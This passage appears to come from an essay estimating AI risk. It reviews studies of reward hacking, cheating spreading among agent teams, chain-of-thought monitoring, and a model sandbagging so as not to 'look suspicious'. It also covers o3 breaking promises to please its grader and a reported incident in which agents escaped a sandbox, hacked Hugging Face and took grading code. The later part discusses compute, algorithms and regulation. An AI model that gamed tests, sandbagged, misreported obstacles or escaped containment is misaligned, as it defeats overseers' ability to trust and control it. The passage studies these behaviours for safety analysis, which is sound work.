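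Matthew Barnett made a narrower argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). When asked whether a plan was acceptable, GPT-4 usually gave the answer an ordinary person would. Barnett thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected a system that could do this to be much harder to build. If so, its existence should have made them more optimistic.

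Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He argued that a superintelligence would understand human values very well whatever its goals, so this understanding would not show that it shared them.

That is a strong reply to anyone who infers good behavior from good understanding, but a weaker one to Barnett, whose main point was that people now have a usable judge. Developers can have one model grade another's behavior during training, which nobody could have done with a program that could only play board games. This helps only if the model in training learns to do what the judge is meant to reward, rather than whatever the judge scores highly.

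Models can also learn bad habits from text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, or get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, yet training on them could make the models cheat more or less often. The researchers called the results preliminary.

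### Following instructions

The user of a language model can just ask for what they want, whereas the developer of a game-playing agent has to express it as a score. Leike's evidence included InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings at fairly low cost. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had no such training but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters.

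Most of those instructions were easy to obey, but models obey less reliably when doing so would keep them from a good score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this case in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming exercises that included a defective automated test. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), they were instructed not to circumvent the test and could report the problem instead.

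When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Seeing other agents cheat had a much larger effect:

| Agents who had contact with cheating | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Saw only legitimate work | 4% |
| Had earlier seen an accepted cheat, now on a new problem | 70% | Had earlier seen an empty record | 32% |
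| Had a cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents | 44% | Had no cheating neighbor | 2% |

Rejecting cheats didn't do much to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

A developer who tested these models one at a time would have correctly concluded that they rarely cheat alone, but would have badly misjudged how they behave in teams. But most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so the high percentages measure how readily cheating spreads, not how often it starts. The models also differed a lot. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

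Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tried something similar in an ordinary software project. He planted an approved test hack in the code and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack, so the true rate of copying in that setting is probably below about 1.5%. Mawer thinks his results differ from Vaid's because cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself.

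Google DeepMind had a less deliberate demonstration. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving theorems and sharing accepted proofs in a common library. One agent found that it could change what a theorem's symbols meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically accepted the false proofs, and other agents found them in the library while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the exploit cleared the other 34 in 27 minutes.

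About 24% of the agents objected. They audited the fakes, warned the others, boycotted the exploit and filed complaints, but they could not stop it. They outnumbered the cheats, who still got every remaining problem marked as solved. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding and using an exploit, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and a shared library can pass it to the rest. Good behavior by the typical agent is therefore much more reassuring when people use agents singly than in large teams.

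### Reading the reasoning

A hard problem takes more steps than the network can perform in one pass, so reasoning models write down intermediate results and read them back. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this written reasoning gives overseers an unusual but fragile chance to notice an intention to misbehave.

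Models sometimes state their motives openly in their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody could have learned this from the solution alone. In another case, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray-looking block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

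But a model's written reasoning is not necessarily the computation that produced its answer. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) says that overseers would like to find out, among other things, whether a model's reasoning is "load-bearing" or a rationalization of an answer it had already reached.

There is some evidence of a gap between what models write and what influences their behavior. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without writing about the grader. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers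 suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed, which indicates that the unwritten representation was affecting what the model did.

Readable reasoning still has some value. In the same tests, a monitor would have had something to read in nearly a third of transcripts, which would not be possible with a system that never put its thoughts into words. But this advantage depends on developers' ongoing choices. Training that penalizes suspicious reasoning favors models that leave it out, and a more efficient design might not reason in words at all.

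### Shaping character, or teaching the model to please its grader

Belrose and Pope also emphasized how much control training gives developers. A parent or an employer can influence a person only from outside, but a developer can adjust the network itself and rerun the same situation thousands of times until the response improves.

OpenAI has published the best evidence that this works beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic scenarios in fields such as health, science and education. The scenarios called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). Models trained on these scenarios with reinforcement learning improved on more than 80% of the 50-plus alignment benchmarks. That is encouraging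 because reinforcement learning is the stage of training that worries people most.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the core experiment with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not released its data. They found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, after 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts. The effect was much weaker in two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If the first explanation is right, more capable models will need better character-training data, which someone must be able to produce.

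However, a model that scores high on an alignment benchmark may have become honest, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty. Both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation company Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart.

They took two copies of the same model and gave each a different belief about its grader. They did this by training the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks, on the theory that a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature f while another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Then:

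Grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other authority wants f

A model that does what users or developers want should have a negative gap. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The design needs an opposing authority because, in early trials without one, models often assumed that all the parties wanted the same thing.

The researchers first used matters of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested copies of o3 saved at several points during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the training had not simply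 made the model more responsive to everyone.

They then tested the model on a choice that matters. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to be impossible without it.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
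| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. When the model believed honesty would be rewarded, it was more honest late in training than early, so a developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that capability training had improved the model's character. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's account of the same work, reports a similar pattern on a second test, in which refusing to falsify regulatory reports has bad consequences for the model.

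The result supports Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett. The model's reasoning often acknowledged that what the grader rewarded conflicted with what OpenAI wanted. The model understood OpenAI's preference but still did what the grader rewarded.

Still, these were unfinished copies of one model, and nobody knows how much the released o3's further training changed. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 said the biggest question was whether later training undoes the reasoning about reward or only masks it, and that the reasoning was "definitely not completely undone". The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training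 may have been too light or too narrow to produce it.

### Which traits training favors

Recent theory offers a reason why the breadth of training could matter. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

Change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

For a language model, fitness is how strongly training reinforces an answer. A trait can spread without being rewarded if it tends to occur in rewarded answers. In one experiment, the reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers constructed a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The equation tracked the trait's level very well.

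Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and each update multiplies the odds of such answers by 1.1. Their share is about 1.1% after one update and 54% after 50. If there were no such answers at the start, training would have none to reinforce, and their share would stay at zero.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalizes this kind of accounting. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

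Counting training steps helps explain the prediction. Suppose 1,000 steps are spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced for 100 steps, while working out what the grader rewards is useful everywhere and is reinforced for all 1,000. If the same steps are spread over 1,000 environments, the narrow habit gets only one step of reinforcement, while working out what the grader rewards still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reached a similar conclusion. Reward-seeking needed more variety to become dominant when it was rarer at the start, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting point.

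Wanting to help the user is also useful in many environments, so training on a variety of them should favor it too. Reward-seeking earns a higher score only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, which happens whenever a grader makes mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four simple games with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. In a large set of environments, some graders will have such loopholes.

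Varied reinforcement learning is one way developers make models more generally capable. If the theory is right, some of the progress that makes language models more likely to prevail over other kinds of AI also makes them more likely to aim at satisfying their graders. Anthropic has found that models that learned to reward hack in its own training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect.

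A model may pursue good scores without pursuing power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly centered on performing well in training and evaluations. A score-seeking model might be fairly easy to manage while people control the scores. The danger grows when deceiving the graders or taking over the grading is an easier way to get a good score than doing the work.

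### Studying weaker models first

Leike put a lot of weight on iteration, the chance to find and fix problems between generations of models, which is also what makes a slow takeoff attractive. People have now been iterating on language models for several years, and the three experiments above were possible only because the models already exist.

Tools for looking inside the models may also be improving. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined the neurons of an open model, Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts. If that holds for other models, understanding a whole network could be much more practical than researchers had assumed. Africa calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

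AI can also help audit other models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover behaviors that the researchers had planted in them. After training, it did this about as well as the much larger Opus 4.6. But auditors, like the models they audit, can learn to exploit their reward. The first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang also cite a recent benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against models that had been hardened to resist them.

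The deeper objection is that researchers study models too weak to take over, but need to know how models strong enough to do so will behave. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a method has to work on the first system strong enough to kill everyone, after people have tried it only on weaker systems. Apollo Research makes a related point in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), writing that its own tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo has therefore moved its main effort from testing current models to working out how behavior changes with training.

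Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how much evidence current models provide, and this is one of their main disagreements in the discussion that Patel recorded. Patel describes today's AIs as, by and large, pretty nice, and the two differ on how relevant that is to the way far more powerful AIs would treat people. The experiment on o3 suggests one way to make progress on the question, which is to change what a model believes the grader wants and see whether it stays nice. If its niceness depends on those beliefs, it should be a poor guide to how the model would behave once no grader has any power over it. If the niceness persists, it is much better evidence.

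### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI provided evidence on the optimistic view from outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, reports that the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

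METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code.

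There had been signs of trouble before the break-in. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that large waves of activity on the internet followed in June. It also mentions a similar incident involving Anthropic in July, in which the AI manipulated people.

An optimist can fairly point out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual restrictions for the test, and that the task was to hack. As Brinsa notes, the models had not spontaneously developed a political agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 700 may not be typical. The agents' written reasoning also helped investigators work out what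 the agents had been doing.

But nobody was able to use that reasoning to stop the agents in time. The agents also sought information about the grader, as the theory of reward-seeking would predict, and went to extraordinary lengths to get it. Cheating spread among them much as it did in Vaid's teams. They behaved worse than DeepMind's agents in one respect, since there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks this too may be because the agents who found the board were already inclined to cheat.

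How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they believed before. Suppose a person gave even odds that training makes language models respect limits under pressure, and put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it does and 15% if it doesn't, for an average of 10%. If such an incident is three times as likely when training doesn't have that effect, the average rises to 12.5%. The reduced restrictions are a reason not to use a ratio much higher than three.

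### Safety that depends on weakness

None of this has led to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

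The reason for a low risk matters a great deal when capabilities are growing. Leaving safeguards aside, the risk from a model is roughly:

Risk = chance that it could cause a catastrophe × chance that it would if it could

Two models could each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe today for different reasons. The first might have a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance of doing so if able, while the second has a 50% chance of being able and a 1% chance of doing so if able. Their safety records would look the same. If both were certain to be able to cause one, the risk would be 50% for the first and 1% for the second.

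METR gave no such numbers, but its explanation suggests that Anthropic's July models are fairly close to the first kind. This kind of safety decreases as models become more capable. It is also no reason to prefer language models, because a weak system of any other design would be safe in the same way.

OpenAI's results from November fit the same concern. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming agent substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.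 If models become more capable while their inclination to misbehave stays about the same, the product of capability and inclination rises.

### How much of the discount is left

The case for discounting the risk is strongest for models that get most of their ability from imitating human text and that people use one at a time and under supervision. Their behavior draws fairly directly on their knowledge of human values, and reinforcement learning has had little chance to change that. The case is weakest for systems that learn from their own results for long periods or stop reasoning in words, because they mostly lack the features that Leike and others pointed to.

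Today's leading models, with their heavy reinforcement learning, lie between these extremes. The last section put the risk at 7.5% for models that mostly imitate, 15% for models shaped mainly by reinforcement learning and 30% for another paradigm. On those figures, the risk is 22.5 points lower for models that mostly imitate than for another paradigm, and models shaped mainly by reinforcement learning keep two-thirds of that reduction. The results on promises and on cheating in teams suggest that two-thirds is somewhat too high. About half seems more reasonable, which would put the risk for these models at about 19%. It shouldn't rise to 30%, because another paradigm would probably have the same trouble with graders and would lack the start from human text.

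That adjustment reverses the earlier result. In the last section, news that language models were winning, mainly through reinforcement learning, lowered the overall risk from 18% to 17.3%. With a risk of 19% for the middle group, the same news raises it from 18.8% to about 20%. The news would leave the overall risk unchanged if the middle group's risk were 16.5%, which would mean the group keeps three-fifths of the discount. Someone could reasonably choose a lower figure if they think that most developers will soon match Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's trials, or that training in good character will work as well on stronger models as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

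## Progress from more compute and progress from better algorithms

A new model can beat expectations because its developer spent far more on training than anyone had guessed or found a way to get more out of an ordinary budget. The test scores may be identical, but the second explanation is usually more worrying. Chips are expensive and hard to hide, and the factories that make them take years to build. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, and anyone who learns it can use it.

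### Splitting a gain in two

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then divided each model's score into two parts:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so the differences in their scores come mainly from compute.

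The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To match one year's rise in b with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

Epoch AI estimates that developers of frontier language models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year since 2020. In the formula, that adds 0.27 a year, so compute and algorithms have contributed about equally. Together they add 0.57 a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly.

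The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold annual gain, the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

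### Algorithms that need scale

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is badly wrong for the most important algorithm of the period. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known innovations on small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

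Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is modest in small experiments but very large in models trained with the most compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single invention whose advantage grows with compute can look like a series of inventions. Suppose a new design matches the old one at 10²⁰ operations and triples its advantage with every tenfold increase in compute. If developers use ten times more compute each year, anyone who keeps comparing the two designs will record a threefold efficiency gain every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year. The gains will stop when compute stops growing.

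If much of the measured progress is of this kind, the sixfold figure is less alarming than it looks. Developers with little compute benefit less from such progress, a limit on compute would slow it, and AI researchers would find it harder to cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. However, the 22,000-fold estimate covers only training on text and stops in 2023, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

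### Data and reinforcement learning

"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes the data experiment that Patel funded. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on various combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

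That is far below sixfold, but the largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han think model research mainly made very large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments can't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without much harm.

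Data is important to AI progress, which might stall once developers can gain little more from filtering the internet, unless artificial data works well. But Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could easily test changes to data by training a model on each version and comparing the results. So this part of AI research might speed up a lot once AI can do it.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify, because it is both a new method and a new way to spend compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much it can add. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). The capability scores below come from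 Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives both the scores and the losses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

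Outsiders also find it hard to interpret changes in the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it had from 2022 to then. But general measures of capability did not accelerate nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI may have improved its algorithms or just used more compute, and outsiders can't tell which from the loss alone.

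Reinforcement learning may explain the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company got a one-time speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning. That conflicts with METR's guess that AI itself caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is less alarming as evidence about takeoff, but it suggests that a major new method takes only about a year to reach a close rival.

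The source of an improvement may matter for alignment too. Kaplan reported on four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In automated audits, their scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. He thinks stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training, while heavy reinforcement learning amplifies any mistake in its rewards. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which could account for its low score. OpenAI has also found that models with better pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

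### Training runs below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He concluded that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability sixfold each year, matching Grok 4 a year later would take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The best Claude models of 2026 are much more capable than Grok 4, which suggests that algorithms have been improving faster than sixfold a year, unless xAI used its compute poorly.

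Compute still matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a million of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Anthropic uses the rest of its compute to serve customers, generate artificial data and run experiments. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

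The formula counts an improvement as algorithmic even if developers needed a great deal of compute to find it. A developer with the same researchers and a tenth of the chips would probably have found fewer such improvements. So an estimate that algorithms contributed half of the progress doesn't mean that half would have happened without more compute.

### Where compute runs short

The supply of compute is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share grows by a third each year from 20%, it will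 reach about 80% within five years.

After that, they can't grow much faster than the supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, if training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, overall progress would slow by about a fifth. If training compute stopped growing, progress would be about half as fast. The slowdown would be larger if many algorithms help only at large scale, or if researchers need more compute to find new ones.

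Unexpected progress that comes from higher spending therefore leaves less room for future progress. A developer would have to use about 26 times as much compute as expected to get an extra year of frontier progress from compute alone. A training run expected to cost $1 billion would instead cost $26 billion. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could afford such a jump once, but not every year. If the extra year came from a better algorithm, the developer would still have its whole budget for the next step.

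Compute limits would take longer to restrict the number of AI agents at work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run models more efficiently than their operations per second suggest.

Compute is also concentrated, which makes it easier to regulate. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Some chips escape controls. The newsletter's October edition (Stewart, 2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia. That is small compared with annual spending of about $1 trillion,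 and each shipment supplies only one buyer, whereas an idea can spread to everyone at once.

### Legal thresholds that stop working

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to define the models that trigger their safety requirements. Suppose that building an AI with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then, models with that capability could fall far below the unchanged threshold.

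Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. How long the lower figure would help depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Extra time from a tenfold lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's small models | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| Sixfold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
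| Ninefold, their estimate for the best algorithms | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

A fixed threshold may miss even the most advanced models. It could still cover them if the leading developers keep making larger training runs, but Kaplan expects that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run.

People who were counting on these laws should raise their estimates of the risk. Suppose someone thought that legal oversight of the decisive model would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%, and was 80% sure the law would cover that model. Their overall estimate was 16.8%. If Kaplan's disclosure lowers that confidence to 40%, the estimate rises to 18.4%. Legislators can change the threshold or add other tests, so the increase should be smaller for anyone who expects them to do so in time.

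### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better algorithms help leading developers as well as those who are behind. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given capability, and a performance effect, in which each developer can do more with the compute it has. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

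Suppose the leader can use 10²⁶ operations for a training run and a follower can use 10²⁴. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the follower needs about 2.6 years to match what the leader can build today. By then the leader can build a model that would take 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms, so the follower is still behind by a factor of 100. The gap will widen if some algorithms work better at scale.

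How much this spread raises the risk depends on which developers are likely to cause a catastrophe. If the danger comes mainly from the first superintelligence, followers matter less, because the leader will probably build it. But the number of developers matters a great deal if any of them could lose control of a sufficiently capable system. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 2% with two developers and about 18% with 20. The leader's head start offers some protection, because researchers can study a new capability and prepare defenses before many others have it. This works only if the leader tells people what it has found and its secrets don't leak.

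### Christiano's proposal to pause algorithmic work

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks current security is too weak to rely on such a head start. Speaking as a private citizen in a November interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continue without precautions that slow them much.

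He argues that during an intelligence explosion, a company's staff may notice that they are losing control of their models and want to stop. Stopping is much easier if their rivals are well behind. But if China has stolen the weights or the methods behind them, it could carry on from the same point, and the company would be under great pressure to continue. Any algorithmic progress before security improves means the company must decide whether to stop sooner, and it increases what could be stolen.

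A thief who stole only the training methods would still need chips to use them. According to the figures above, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that advantage equals about 13 months of algorithmic progress. It offers some protection against the theft of methods, but much less against the theft of finished weights, because the thief would not have to train the model.

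Amodei has objected to pauses in general, and Lifland quotes him calling them "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This is a serious objection if the pause lasts longer than the company's lead. It is weaker against Christiano's version, since those states may steal the AI anyway if the company has poor security. Lifland would go further than Christiano and pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have developers continue as slowly as they could without losing to China.

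Another objection is that a company that pauses alone will lose its place to less careful rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that the company's researchers could work on alignment and products during the pause, and that it could resume training if others didn't follow. Irving allows for two kinds of pause, one that stops only large training runs and one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. Christiano's argument requires something closer to the second, because companies can discover new algorithms in small experiments.

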